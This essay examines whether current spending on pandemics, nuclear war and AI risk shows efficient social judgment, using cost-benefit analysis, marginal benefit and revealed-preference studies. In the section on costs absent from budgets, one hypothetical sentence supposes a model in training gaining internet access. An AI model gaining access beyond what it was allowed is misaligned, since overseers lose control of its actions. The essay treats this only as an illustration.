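# Is current spending on catastrophic risks evidence of efficient judgment?

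## The claim and the ideas it rests on

A catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that would kill a large share of a country's or the world's population. The usual examples are pandemics, nuclear war and disasters caused by artificial intelligence. Risk-reduction spending is the money that governments, companies and donors spend to make such events less likely or less deadly, and the amount differs greatly from one risk to the next. People disagree about whether this allocation of money is evidence of good judgment.

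One side holds that some of these risks are absurdly underfunded. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the head of the World Health Organization, told member states in May 2025 that the world's militaries spend $2.1 billion, roughly the agency's yearly budget, every eight hours. He said it seemed that "somebody switched the price tags" (UN News, 2025). In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that the United States is "seriously underspending" on preventing catastrophes, judged by the same kind of economic test that its agencies already apply to road safety and pollution.

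The other side replies with the efficiency argument, that voters and legislators deliberately chose to spend the money on other things. If a country spends little on a risk, they say, the most likely explanation is that its people, on reflection, care more about other things or think the danger is small, and anyone who calls the risk underfunded has to show otherwise.

### The argument in steps

Written out, it has three premises and a conclusion.

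1. Budgets are choices. Money that goes to one purpose is not there for another, so a budget carries information about what the people who set it wanted.
2. The political process passes on citizens' preferences in rough proportion to their strength.
3. The beliefs behind the choices are about as accurate as the evidence allows, or experience corrects them.

Conclusion: the existing allocation is evidence of reasonable social preferences and reasonable beliefs about risk.

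Hardly anyone disputes that budgets are choices. President Biden liked to repeat a saying of his father's, which appears in the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on His Budget for Fiscal Year 2024* (2023): "Show me your budget. I will tell you what you value." But a budget shows only the priorities of the people who set it, such as a dictator. Inferring society's priorities from it requires the premise about politics, which is that if citizens would give up twice as much to avoid one danger as another, their government's actions must roughly reflect that difference. This premise allows for delay, noise and some lobbying, but not for a persistent bias, such as one under which rare dangers reliably get less than voters would want.

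The claim needs a separate premise about beliefs because people can want the right things and still spend badly. A town that fears floods won't build a flood wall if everyone thinks the river cannot rise. The townspeople might read the evidence correctly from the start, or they might build the wall only after a flood corrects their beliefs. People have had no chance to learn from experience in this way about the very largest risks. Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, and they point out that none has ever happened. Near-misses such as the Cuban Missile Crisis are the closest substitute for that experience.

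Economists have used spending as evidence of what risks people will tolerate. Martin Weitzman had proposed a "Dismal Theorem", according to which, under certain assumptions, the expected loss from very unlikely disasters is unlimited and ordinary economic analysis breaks down. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objected that a society with the preferences the theorem assumes would pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid, however tiny the chance that it would hit. Real societies accept a tiny risk of ruin when removing it would be very expensive. A later version of the paper, summarised in Chicago Policy Review's *Once In A Centillion Years*, notes that the US government was spending about $4 million a year on tracking asteroids and that physicists still run collider experiments that carry some minuscule chance of destroying the Earth. This is a modest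 use of the efficiency argument, because the behaviour is evidence against a theory that would have people spend nearly everything on remote dangers but does not show that $4 million is the right amount.

### A strong version and a weak one

People who make the efficiency argument may mean either of two things, and how much a critic has to prove depends on which one they mean.

On the strong version of the claim, the allocation is efficient, meaning that nobody could do more good by moving a dollar from its present use to another. Some economists, including George Stigler, have defended claims of this kind. Bet On It's *Economists Are Irrational; Is Anyone Else?* describes him as notorious for believing that whatever is stable in social life is efficient. A single pair of programmes is enough to refute the strong version if one saves lives far more cheaply than the other for no reason that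 anyone would endorse.

On the weak version, the current allocation is some evidence about what is worth funding, and a critic needs stronger evidence against it. *Broad market efficiency*, a 2013 post by the charity evaluator GiveWell, offers a good example from philanthropy. It treats efficiency as a spectrum, where the more care and intelligence people already put into finding good opportunities, the harder it is for a newcomer to find something they missed. GiveWell had expected to find very little efficiency in giving, but when it looked for neglected causes, it kept finding that other funders were already there. Asteroid detection, for example, was already receiving tens of millions of dollars, though it sounds like a far-fetched cause that donors would ignore. The post concludes that there is no "easy way to tell which areas are under-funded", and that the only remedy is to do the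 work of finding out who is working on what.

GiveWell did not infer that the money was well divided. In the same post, it said that some causes are extremely underfunded relative to others, and that donors who choose causes strategically could do far more good. The weak version of the claim is therefore compatible with large mistakes in spending. It is a reason to doubt quick judgments that a cause is neglected when they are based only on the cause's oddity or small budget.

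The phrase "burden of proof" obscures this difference. Under the weak version, a critic needs only a good argument, like anyone who disagrees with a reasonably informed crowd. Under the strong version, the critic is claiming to have found something that should not exist if that version is true.

### Efficiency, legitimacy and good intentions

Suppose a freely elected, well-meaning parliament holds an open debate, then votes for flood barriers that will cost $50 million for each life they save and rejects an ambulance service that would save lives at $1 million each. The decision is legitimate, and the country should abide by it until parliament changes its mind. But it is inefficient unless people value the two kinds of rescue very differently. A dictator with good statisticians might divide the same money more efficiently, but would have no right to do so.

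Writers on catastrophe often conflate these matters. The judge Richard Posner argued in his book *Catastrophe* (2004) for applying cost-benefit analysis to extreme risks. One reviewer, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The economics of catastrophe* (2004), answered that "differences in risk perception can only be resolved through political negotiation". That is a defensible view about who should decide, but it isn't evidence that the negotiators reach the right decision. Critics can also call an allocation wasteful without proposing to take the decision away from voters; they may simply be trying to persuade those voters.

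Public support also constrains what governments can spend. Shulman and Thornley call a policy democratically unacceptable if a democratic government could not adopt and maintain it. Their example is extreme sacrifice today for the sake of people who might live in the far future. They reject that policy for governments but still conclude that the United States spends too little on catastrophic risks. Voters may be willing to accept many different budgets, so the survival of the current one shows only that it is one they accept.

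### Expected loss and the value of a statistical life

Comparing how much good different uses of money do requires a way to measure harm that may never occur. The standard measure is expected loss, which is the probability of an event multiplied by the loss if it happens. Posner (2006) gives an example in *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk*. If a tsunami like the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami strikes once a century and kills 250,000 people, the expected loss is 2,500 deaths a year. The yearly cost of protection has to be weighed against those 2,500 deaths, not the full 250,000.

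A danger can have large expected losses even if it kills nobody in an ordinary lifetime. *The Big One* (Parson 2007), a review of Posner's book, gives an estimate of 1,000 to 10,000 expected deaths a year from asteroids, almost all from the largest and rarest impacts.

Cost-benefit analysis compares a policy's costs with its benefits, both in money, and so it needs a price for a lower risk of death. Economists use the value of a statistical life: the sum that people will pay for small reductions in their own risk, scaled up to one expected death avoided. EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a guide from the US Environmental Protection Agency, has the calculation in one line. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to cut their risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000, then

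$100 × 100,000 people = $10 million

is the value of one statistical life in that group. The number is not what anybody would pay to rescue a particular person from certain death. Alan Krupnick, an economist at the research institute Resources for the Future, describes it in Resources for the Future's *Rethinking the Value of a Statistical Life* as the value of lowering your risk of death "by a little bit". The current American figure, in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department has since updated, is $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025.

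Researchers get such figures either by asking people or by observing their choices, such as how much extra pay they require for dangerous jobs and what they spend on smoke alarms and bicycle helmets. Preferences inferred from choices are called revealed preferences. Shulman and Thornley criticise governments' choices by appealing to the choices citizens make about their own money and safety. The argument they attack also treats behaviour as evidence, but it relies on the behaviour of governments.

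A policy passes the cost-benefit test if its total benefits exceed its total costs. The winners could then, in principle, compensate the losers and still be better off, but nothing guarantees that they will. EPA's guide says that the test does not account for how gains and losses fall on different people, and that it should not be the only criterion.

### Equal marginal benefit

Dividing a budget between two dangers also requires knowing the marginal benefit of spending on each, which is the good done by the next dollar rather than the average good done by all the dollars already spent. Posner's tsunami example shows why the two differ. Teaching coastal residents the warning signs and installing sirens would save many lives for little money. Moving whole populations inland would save still more, but in most places the extra safety would not be worth the cost.

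Take two invented risks. A plague causes 1,000 expected deaths a year and a volcano causes 200. The government has $60 million a year for both, and each further $10 million prevents this many deaths a year:

| Spending on that risk | Plague | Volcano |
|---|---|---|
| First $10 million | 60 | 50 |
| Second $10 million | 20 | 40 |
| Third $10 million | 10 | 30 |
| Fourth $10 million | 5 | 20 |
| Fifth $10 million | 5 | 10 |

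The best division spends $20 million on the plague and $40 million on the volcano, and prevents 220 deaths. The last $10 million spent on each risk prevents 20 deaths, while another $10 million on either would prevent only 10, so moving money from one to the other would prevent fewer deaths. An equal split of $30 million each prevents 210. A split in proportion to danger, with $50 million for the plague and $10 million for the volcano, prevents only 150, because most of the plague money goes to measures that prevent few deaths.

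Efficiency therefore requires equal marginal benefit, not equal spending or spending in proportion to danger. Under the best division, the government spends half as much on the plague as on the volcano, even though the plague still kills 920 people a year and the volcano 60.

The rule assumes that each dollar spent on a risk does less good than the one before. It covers only risks that receive some money, because a danger should get nothing if the first dollar spent on it would do less good than the last dollar spent elsewhere. "Good" can include more than the number of lives saved if people also care about how they die or who is at risk.

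A budget can be divided well between two risks and still be much too small. In the example, the last $10 million prevents 20 deaths, or one for every $500,000. If a statistical life is valued at $10 million, spending on both risks should rise until another $10 million prevents only one death. A risk can therefore be underfunded compared with other risks, or compared with everything else that people buy, and full efficiency rules out both kinds of underfunding.

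By this rule, comparisons of total spending look weaker. Tedros's figure of eight hours of military spending does not show what another $100 million would achieve at his agency or in an army. Posner's complaint that catastrophic risks do not get attention in proportion to their severity has the same weakness. Parson was persuaded by Posner's case for doing more about individual risks, but found the general framework thin and unevenly applied. This is roughly what the rule would lead one to expect, since severity alone cannot determine where the next dollar should go.

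*What is Richard Posner So Afraid Of?* (Bailey, 2005), an article in the magazine Reason, reports a talk in which Posner put the cost of a bioterrorist plague that killed 100 million Americans at $1 quadrillion. The federal government was spending $2 billion a year on research to prevent one. Posner divided the spending by the cost and got an implied probability of 1 in 500,000 a year. He thought the true probability was much higher, and concluded that Americans were spending too little.

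Bailey replied that Posner had left out intelligence work, military action against terrorists, commercial biotechnology and modern communications, all of which offer some protection. He guessed that including them would put the implied probability between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, which is much harder to call complacent. Given Posner's loss figure, that range implies spending of $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, most of it for other reasons.

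Neither calculation measures the value of additional spending. Posner's division treats $2 billion as the price of removing the whole risk. If it removed only a hundredth of the risk, the same budget would break even at a probability of 1 in 5,000. Bailey's larger total has the opposite weakness, because a country can spend a trillion dollars on things that would happen to help in a plague and still leave a cheap, effective vaccine programme unfunded.

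## What is spent on pandemics, nuclear war and AI

Posner and Bailey reached different conclusions about bioterrorism because they counted different spending. The same problem arises with every catastrophic risk, since a count can be narrow, including only spending to reduce the risk, or broad, including everything spent in the same field, such as nuclear arsenals or the whole AI industry. For 2025, spending is highest for pandemics and lowest for AI on the narrow count, and the order is reversed on the broad count.

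### Pandemics

For the United States, the nearest thing to a narrow count is the budget for medical countermeasures, which are the vaccines, drugs, tests and stockpiles that civilians would need in a health emergency. Congress provided $6.7 billion for them in fiscal year 2025, according to the *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026) from the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response, the federal agency that coordinates this work. About $2.9 billion went to research at the National Institutes of Health, $2.1 billion to late-stage development and first purchases, and $1 billion to the national stockpile.

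Even this count is too broad, because it includes antidotes to chemical weapons, treatments for radiation sickness and drugs against resistant bacteria, and too narrow, because it leaves out the Pentagon's own countermeasure programmes. The trade magazine Leader's Edge (2025) put the combined funding of the federal bodies involved in biodefence at more than $20 billion in 2024, three times this count. Much of the difference comes from agencies that also do many other things. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had a core budget of $9.2 billion in fiscal 2026, but ASPR counts only about $410 million of the CDC money requested that year as countermeasure spending.

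The Trump administration has cut some of this work and proposed to cut more. It cancelled about $500 million of mRNA vaccine research, as CPTV's *Public health experts dismayed by RFK Jr.'s defunding of mRNA vaccine research* reports. The main federal institute for infectious disease told its staff to remove the words "biodefense" and "pandemic preparedness" from its web pages, according to Scientific American's *Key NIH research institute told to remove references to 'pandemic preparedness'*. For fiscal 2027 the White House asked for $3.3 billion for ASPR, $355 million less than the year before. ASPR's *FY 2027 President's Budget Request* lists the programmes that would end, including a $240 million scheme to prepare hospitals for emergencies and a reserve of 260,000 medical volunteers. The White House also wants to reduce the CDC's core budget to $5.5 billion and move several CDC programmes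 elsewhere, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Because of those moves, the drop in the CDC's budget may overstate the cut.

Congress often departs from the White House's spending requests. For fiscal 2026 the White House requested about $2.5 billion for countermeasure development and the stockpile, and Congress provided about $3.2 billion. In June 2026 a House committee refused to cut the CDC by nearly half, according to COSSA's *FY 2027 House LHHS Appropriations Analysis* (2026), while the Senate postponed its own bills indefinitely. R&D World reports that the House bill would still cut $1 billion from the CDC and $237 million from hospital preparedness. Disagreements this large make it hard to say which branch's figure reflects the country's preference.

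CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump* (2026) reports that the agencies estimate they need $53.5 billion over fiscal 2027 to 2029, compared with $20 billion if funding stays flat. ASPR says that the estimate ignores competing priorities. It therefore shows what specialists would buy if nothing else competed for the money, and it can't show that those purchases would be better than other uses of it.

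International spending is smaller. The World Health Organization's budget of roughly $2.1 billion a year has to cover all its work, from malaria to maternal health, and the White House's 2027 budget request would end American funding for it (Ravelo, 2026, *Trump Budget Health Aid Cuts*). Governments set up the Pandemic Fund in November 2022 to pay for preparedness in poorer countries. It is partly meant to break a "cycle of panic and neglect" in which funding rises after an outbreak and then falls. Its 28 contributors have pledged nearly $3 billion (Pandemic Fund, 2026). It has awarded $1.4 billion of that over three rounds, and applicants asked for more than six times what was available (Pandemic Fund, 2026, *2nd Progress Report Executive Summary*). The latest round, in February 2026, gave $499.6 million to 20 projects.

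The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which finances vaccines against epidemic diseases, also depends on contributions. Devex reports that Congress's 2026 spending bill set aside $615.6 million for global health security, which covers American payments to CEPI and the Pandemic Fund.

Spending on the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans germ weapons, is on a different scale. UNODA's *Voluntary contributions support BWC implementation* describes how the treaty's support unit has to seek voluntary contributions to help African countries put the treaty into practice. The Government of Canada's *Strengthening the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention* (2026) lists a grant of C$4.5 million over three years for similar work in Africa, Southeast Asia and the Pacific.

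### Nuclear war

The nine nuclear-armed states spent $118.8 billion on their arsenals in 2025, 19 per cent more than in 2024, according to *Premeditated* (2026) by the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons. The campaign is an advocacy group, but it shows how it calculated each country's figure. It estimates that the United States spent $69.2 billion, more than the other eight together, followed by China at $13.5 billion, Britain at $12.6 billion and Russia at $9.5 billion.

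Some of these figures are little better than guesses. China publishes nothing reliable, so ICAN takes 4 per cent of an outside estimate of Chinese military spending, a share based on reports from 2011 and 2020. For North Korea, it assumes that the armed forces receive 35 per cent of national income and the nuclear programme 6 per cent of that. Even the American figure adds $20 billion that Congress provided for warheads to $49.2 billion that the Pentagon only requested for missiles, bombers and submarines. The uncertainty has less effect on the world total, which would rise by 11 per cent if China spent twice what ICAN estimates.

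Far less money goes to keeping nuclear weapons from spreading or going off. The largest item is the US Department of Energy's non-proliferation work, which includes securing material that could go into a bomb and has recently cost a little over $2 billion a year. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The agency's regular budget is very roughly half a billion dollars, part of which pays for unrelated work on medicine and power.

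Private donors add very little. Four of them, including Longview Philanthropy and Carnegie, founded the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers in 2025 because promising projects often needed more money than any one donor could give. According to Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report*, the consortium received nearly 500 applications in its first open call and chose 12 projects, for a total of $5.44 million. The nuclear-armed states spend that much on their arsenals every 24 minutes.

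Neither that comparison nor Tedros's comparison with eight hours of military spending shows what the next dollar would achieve. The number of rejected applications doesn't show this either, since the consortium may have turned away hundreds of good projects or may have funded the only dozen worth funding. Its reviewers' rating of the best application it rejected would be better evidence.

### Artificial intelligence

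Donors provide most of the AI safety money that outsiders can trace. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, lists eleven funders whose giving totals about $550 million in 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for $400 million of the 2025 total and $1 billion of the 2026 total. Many entries are best guesses. The compiler estimated Longview's 2026 figure by doubling what Longview had moved in the first half of the year. The list also counts some money twice because funders give to one another.

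In *AI safety philanthropic capital*, the forum writer PierreChuzeville (2026) uses a stricter definition and reaches a much smaller total, $220 million for 2025. The bulletin's total probably includes much that a strict count would exclude. Its figure for Coefficient draws partly on a fund for catastrophic risks in general, and its $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation in 2026 belongs to a programme that also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people.

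Governments have paid for some of this research too. In 2023 Britain announced £100 million for a taskforce that became its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. The US National Science Foundation set aside $20 million over two years for safety research, a quarter of it from Open Philanthropy.

AI developers don't publish what they spend on their own safety teams, which leaves a big gap in the record. The columnist Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, guessed that everyone working on the problem might fit on a single transatlantic flight. If that means 300 people, each costing $1 million a year in pay and overheads, the companies would be spending $300 million a year before paying for any computing. That is more than half of what donors gave in 2025. Even with full access to the accounts, someone would have to decide what counts as safety spending,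 because some work, such as training a model to follow instructions reliably, makes the model both safer and easier to sell.

Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026* cites a projection that total AI spending worldwide will rise 44 per cent, from $1.75 trillion in 2025 to $2.52 trillion in 2026. The bulletin's donors gave $1 for every $3,200 of that spending in 2025 and will give about $1 for every $1,400 in 2026. The ratio is a poor guide to neglect because the total includes spending that adds little to the danger, such as a bank's purchase of software to read invoices.

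### How the ranking changes with the count

| Risk | Narrow count | Broad count |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemics | $6.7 billion for US medical countermeasures in 2025, per ASPR | More than $20 billion for US biodefence bodies in 2024, per Leader's Edge |
| Nuclear war | Roughly $2.5 billion a year for US non-proliferation work and the IAEA | $118.8 billion for nine arsenals in 2025, per ICAN |
| AI | $0.22 billion from donors in 2025, per PierreChuzeville, or $0.55 billion, per the *AI safety funder bulletin*; developers' own spending undisclosed | $1.75 trillion worldwide in 2025, per Brookings |

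The pandemic figures cover one country and the broad figures for the other risks cover many, so the table understates pandemic spending. Nuclear war still ranks above pandemics on the broad count when both are limited to the United States, which spends $69.2 billion on its arsenal and something over $20 billion on biodefence. The order at the bottom of the narrow count is less certain. If donors actually give $1.8 billion to AI safety in 2026, and developers spend another billion on their own teams, spending on AI will have overtaken spending on nuclear war.

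Private donors have their own priorities, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund clearly disagrees with the US government about which risk should get additional money. The fund, which Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn finances, allocated about $34 million in 2025. Roughly $29 million went to AI, $2.6 million to biosecurity and almost nothing to other catastrophic risks.

This is a problem for the efficiency argument. Someone who thinks that societies reasonably worry more about pandemics than about AI can cite the narrow column but not the broad one, because hardly anyone buys AI to prevent an AI disaster. The pattern of spending can't be evidence until somebody decides which spending to count, and that decision already depends on a theory of what makes the world safer.

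### Is a missile prevention or part of the danger?

Spending on nuclear deterrence is the hardest to classify. Defenders of deterrence hold that countries avoid attacking one another because they fear nuclear retaliation. If they are right, much of the $118.8 billion belongs in the narrow count, and far more is spent on preventing nuclear war than on reducing either of the other two risks. ICAN holds that nuclear weapons "provide no protection" against today's threats, in which case the same money increases the danger.

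Nuclear missiles can make a war between great powers less likely but far deadlier. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without nuclear weapons the chance of such a war is 1 per cent a year and the war would kill 50 million people. The expected loss is 500,000 deaths a year. If a war with nuclear weapons would kill a billion people, deterrence saves lives on average only if it pushes the yearly chance of war below 1 in 2,000. Someone who thinks the chance is 1 in 10,000 will expect 100,000 deaths a year and see the arsenal as excellent protection, while someone who thinks it is 1 in 500 will expect 2 million and see the same arsenal as a catastrophic danger.

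We can't tell from history which of them is right. If the chance of nuclear war were 1 in 500 every year, the world would still get through eighty years without one about 85 per cent of the time. So the absence of nuclear war since the bombings of 1945 doesn't prove that deterrence works, though people often cite it as proof.

Separating the money by purpose helps a little. The American warhead agency dismantles old weapons as well as building new ones, so everyone can agree that some of the spending ICAN counts reduces risk. The benefit of enlarging an arsenal is also separate from the value of having one. France has about 290 warheads and spends $7.7 billion a year, while the United States has about 5,000 and spends nine times as much. If a few hundred warheads are enough to deter an attack, most of the American money pays for something else, such as the ability to protect allies or destroy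 an enemy's missiles before launch. Someone who believes in deterrence can therefore leave much of the American budget out of the narrow count.

### Costs that no budget records

Some of the most important ways to reduce a risk hardly appear in budgets, because they involve delaying something or not doing it at all. For example, an AI developer might stop work on its most capable models for eleven days to investigate after finding that a model in training has gained access to the internet.

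The pause would be hard to find in the company's accounts, because the company goes on paying for its staff and chips as before. It gives up eleven days of progress on its best models. As an illustration, if it spends $20 billion a year on computing for research, eleven idle days waste about $600 million, more than all the donors in the bulletin gave in 2025. The loss is much smaller if the chips can do other work, and larger if a rival uses the time to win customers. A tally of AI safety spending would include at most the salaries of the people who investigated.

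Government budgets also omit some of the burden of regulation. When a government requires laboratories that handle dangerous viruses to install better containment, its budget includes the inspectors' pay. The laboratories bear most of the burden, since they buy the equipment and delay or never run some experiments.

A treaty can cost even less. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification and little machinery, so people often call it weak. CBW Events (2026) points out that biological weapons nevertheless did not spread in the way many commentators had feared, and gives the treaty much of the credit. If that is right, one of the most effective measures against man-made plagues has required little from governments beyond diplomats' time and a decision not to build the weapons.

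Budgets make some risks look more neglected than they are. Preparing for a pandemic means buying things such as vaccines and masks, and those purchases appear in budgets. A government worried about AI could get a great deal of safety from a rule or a delay while spending almost nothing. A small safety budget might mean that people have ignored the danger, or that they are dealing with it in ways that cost the government little. Telling which is true requires looking at the rules and how firmly they are enforced.

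### How fast AI safety funding has grown

The usual estimate for worldwide spending on AI safety in 2020 is about $50 million. The strict count for 2025, $220 million, is more than four times that, and the bulletin's figure of $550 million is eleven times that. Over five years, these increases amount to growth of roughly 35 and 60 per cent a year. If the bulletin's expectations for 2026 hold, giving will more than triple that year. These figures rest on different definitions, so the exact multiples are not very reliable, but every version shows rapid growth.

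Most of the recent increase comes from organisations that were already in the field. Coefficient, Longview and the Swiss non-profit Macroscopic account for about $960 million of the extra $1.2 billion that the bulletin expects in 2026. Most of the rest would come from the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI and gave nothing to AI safety in 2025. So far, the growth comes from a few institutions rather than from a broad change in public attitudes.

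Defenders of the efficiency argument can explain the growth in spending on AI risk since 2020 as learning. AI systems improved enormously, the danger came to look more serious, and donors responded, as the premise about beliefs predicts. Critics can reply that researchers had been warning about advanced AI for years before 2020. If those warnings already justified spending several hundred million dollars a year, the later growth corrected a mistake. The two sides disagree about what a careful donor should have concluded from the evidence available in 2020, and later spending figures can't settle that.

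Some of the growth may reflect donors' wealth more than their beliefs about the risk. In PierreChuzeville's model, future funding depends on the wealth of the OpenAI Foundation and of the founders of Anthropic, another leading AI developer. In the model's central case, one extra percentage point of Anthropic owned by its founders changes yearly funding for AI safety by about $326 million, which is one and a half times the strict count for the whole field in 2025.

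The same model also limits how quickly new money can do good. In its scenario, the funding available for AI safety jumps to $6.8 billion in 2028, when the donors can sell their shares, but the author assumes that the field could use only $0.9 billion of that responsibly. The rest would have to wait for trained researchers and working organisations, and the field could not absorb the full amount until 2033. The author is careful not to call this a forecast. Still, if a shortage of trained people is the real limit, a large budget in 2028 cannot fully make up for a low one in 2020.

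## Inferring what a society wants from its budgets

Quite different wishes and beliefs can lead to the same budget. The best-known attempt to infer which dangers a society finds acceptable from those it lives with began with technology rather than public spending. In 1969 Chauncey Starr, the dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, proposed in *Science* that accident records would show how much risk people accept in return for a given benefit. He assumed that society had found, by trial and error, an "essentially optimum" balance between the risks and benefits of any familiar activity. If he was right, researchers can learn what risks people would tolerate from the statistics, without asking them.

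### Starr's accident records

Starr compared the death rates of several activities with their benefits in dollars. According to *Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975), he found that the risk people accept rises roughly with the cube of the benefit, and that they accept about 1,000 times as much risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, as from hazards they can't avoid.

Otway and Cohen fitted curves to Starr's own data and got different results from his. For voluntary activities, risk rose with the 1.8 power of the benefit. For involuntary ones, it rose with roughly the sixth power, though that curve rested on three points (cars, airliners and electric power). Under Starr's rule, people will accept eight times the risk from an activity with twice the benefit. Under the refitted curves, they will accept about three and a half times the risk if the activity is voluntary and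 about 64 times if it isn't.

Starr's inputs were also questionable. He used miners' entire wage as a measure of what people want in return for danger. When Otway and Cohen subtracted the $2 an hour that miners earned for the work itself, the cubic relationship became a nearly straight line. Starr also estimated that electricity was worth about $1,000 a year to each American, based on how much national income would fall without it. Otway and Cohen pointed out that the industry's output was worth at most $100 per person.

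Better data would fix some of this, but not the gap between actual and perceived danger. People chose an activity based on how dangerous they thought it was, but nobody recorded those beliefs. Accident records show only how many people the activity killed.

The geneticist Joshua Lederberg raised another objection in The Washington Post's *Atomic Risk Hard to Rate In Terms of Electrocution* (1970). Starr had counted four deaths a year for each large conventional power station and used that figure as a standard for nuclear plants. Lederberg calculated that a reactor accident that caused ten fatal cancers would meet the standard if it happened once every two and a half years. But he could pay for safer wiring and better appliances at home, and what he paid measured how much he valued the extra safety. He couldn't buy such protection against a nuclear accident, and he wasn't sure where he could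 emigrate to escape one. People who put up with a danger reveal a preference for it only if they had an alternative, and individuals have no alternative to putting up with most catastrophic risks.

Starr protested that he had only described the trade-offs society makes, without recommending them. That defense doesn't work for the efficiency argument, whose conclusion is that the trade-offs are reasonable.

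### Asking people directly

In 1978 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and his colleagues tested Starr's assumption by asking 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. The members also stated how much risk from each would be acceptable. If society had found the right balance, people should have been broadly content with current risks, and riskier activities should have had greater benefits.

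The respondents thought most current risks were too high, and the risks they perceived had little systematic relationship to the benefits. The pattern Starr expected did appear in the risks they considered acceptable, since they were willing to tolerate more risk from more beneficial activities. So the respondents had something like the preferences Starr attributed to them, but they didn't think current risks matched them.

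Later surveys repeated the finding. In *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein conclude that people are dissatisfied with how markets and regulators have balanced risks against benefits. They also report that the risks people will accept depend on familiarity, control, fairness and the potential for catastrophe, as well as on whether a risk is voluntary.

A defender of Starr can answer that people can call the risk of driving unacceptable without saying what they would give up to reduce it, and they might refuse to give up anything. Seventy-six members of a civic organisation are also a small and unusual sample. The survey is therefore weak evidence that society should spend more on safety, but it is better evidence against the assumption that people approve of the balance they live with.

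### Why trial and error fails for the largest risks

Starr's assumption has some merit for ordinary dangers. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that people discover safety through trial and error rather than design it, and that risks fall over time as they learn. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Risks in the Modern World* summarises his view with approval. Tens of thousands of Americans die on the roads every year, for example, so if a new kind of brake works, the difference soon appears in the crash statistics.

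Someone still has to look at the statistics and act on them. Zeckhauser and Viscusi, in *Risk Within Reason*, write that American society "seems reluctant to look closely at the bargains it has struck" over risk. They complain that society may impose strict and expensive emission standards while ignoring the haphazard operation of nuclear weapons plants.

A government may have no outcomes by which to judge its spending on a rare catastrophe. Suppose the chance of some global disaster is 1 in 1,000 a year, and a government could halve it by doubling its budget. The probability of getting through the next fifty years without the disaster is 95.1 per cent if the budget stays the same and 97.5 per cent if it doubles. Two countries that made opposite decisions would very likely have identical records fifty years later.

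Smaller disasters are in between. The US Army Corps of Engineers estimated that New Orleans had a 0.33 per cent chance of flooding each year, or almost 10 per cent over thirty years (Posner 2008, *Public policy towards catastrophe*). A city with bad flood defences could therefore go a generation without finding out. But if a hundred low-lying cities faced the same odds, one would flood about every three years, and the others could learn from it. For an event that kills most people on Earth, there is no other world to learn from, and a single error might leave nobody to apply the lesson.

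Experience can still help indirectly. Small outbreaks show how well hospitals cope, and false alarms have exposed faults in nuclear warning systems. But these events test only parts of the system, so a government can't learn from them whether its total spending on the risk is half or twice what it should be.

### What a highway agency behaved as if it wanted

A more careful way to infer preferences is to study many decisions by one organisation and compare what it chose with what it turned down. The economist Daniel McFadden developed such a method in the mid-1970s and applied it to the California Division of Highways, which chose among routes for new freeways.

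The idea is to give each possible route a score. In a simplified version,

score = (a × drivers' time saved) − (b × construction cost) − (c × homes demolished)

where a, b and c are weights that the researcher doesn't know. The agency will usually pick the route with the highest score, but not always, because it also responds to things the researcher can't see. The standard model of this kind, which McFadden himself developed, makes the probability of choosing a route equal to

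e^(score of that route) ÷ the sum of e^(score) over all the routes

so that a route with one point more than another is about 2.7 times as likely to win. The researcher then finds the weights that make the agency's actual choices most probable. If c turned out to be 50,000 times as large as b, the agency would have behaved as if sparing a home were worth $50,000.

McFadden (1976), in *The Revealed Preferences of a Government Bureaucracy*, used the method to test what form of cost-benefit calculation the highway agency's choices followed, how it implicitly valued indirect costs and benefits, and whether politics influenced its routes. Others have used similar reasoning to infer how much regulators implicitly value avoiding a case of cancer.

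McFadden claimed only that an organisation behaves *as if* it followed the rule he inferred. Perhaps nobody at the agency had considered what a home was worth. Engineers may have drawn up the routes, local politicians may have vetoed some of them, and a budget office may have struck out the most expensive. The weights describe the combined result of these decisions, and may not match what any of these people wanted, let alone what Californians wanted.

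The weights also depend on who pays. The federal government covered 90 per cent of the cost of most interstate highways, so a state agency that cared only about its own budget would have treated a $10 million saving as worth $1 million. An economist using total construction costs would have concluded that the agency cared surprisingly little about money.

A more recent study similar to McFadden's shows that such weights can include a desire for political support. In *Political Preferences and Transport Infrastructure*, Fajgelbaum, Gaubert and colleagues (2023) examined the plans for California's high-speed railway, which voters approved in a 2008 referendum. They found that support was greater in neighbourhoods that stood to gain more from the line. Comparing the planned network with alternative designs, they inferred that the planners placed a strong weight on winning political support.

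That isn't necessarily a failure, because planners who want votes have a reason to give voters what they value. But inferring the public's wishes from an agency's behaviour depends on the second premise of the efficiency argument, that political decisions reflect preferences in proportion to their strength.

McFadden also had better evidence than anyone studying catastrophic risks has. Highway planners make many decisions between known alternatives, and an outsider can estimate the costs and effects of each. But a government sets only one biodefence budget a year, usually close to the previous year's, and nobody knows how many deaths a larger one would have prevented.

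### Running cost-benefit analysis backwards

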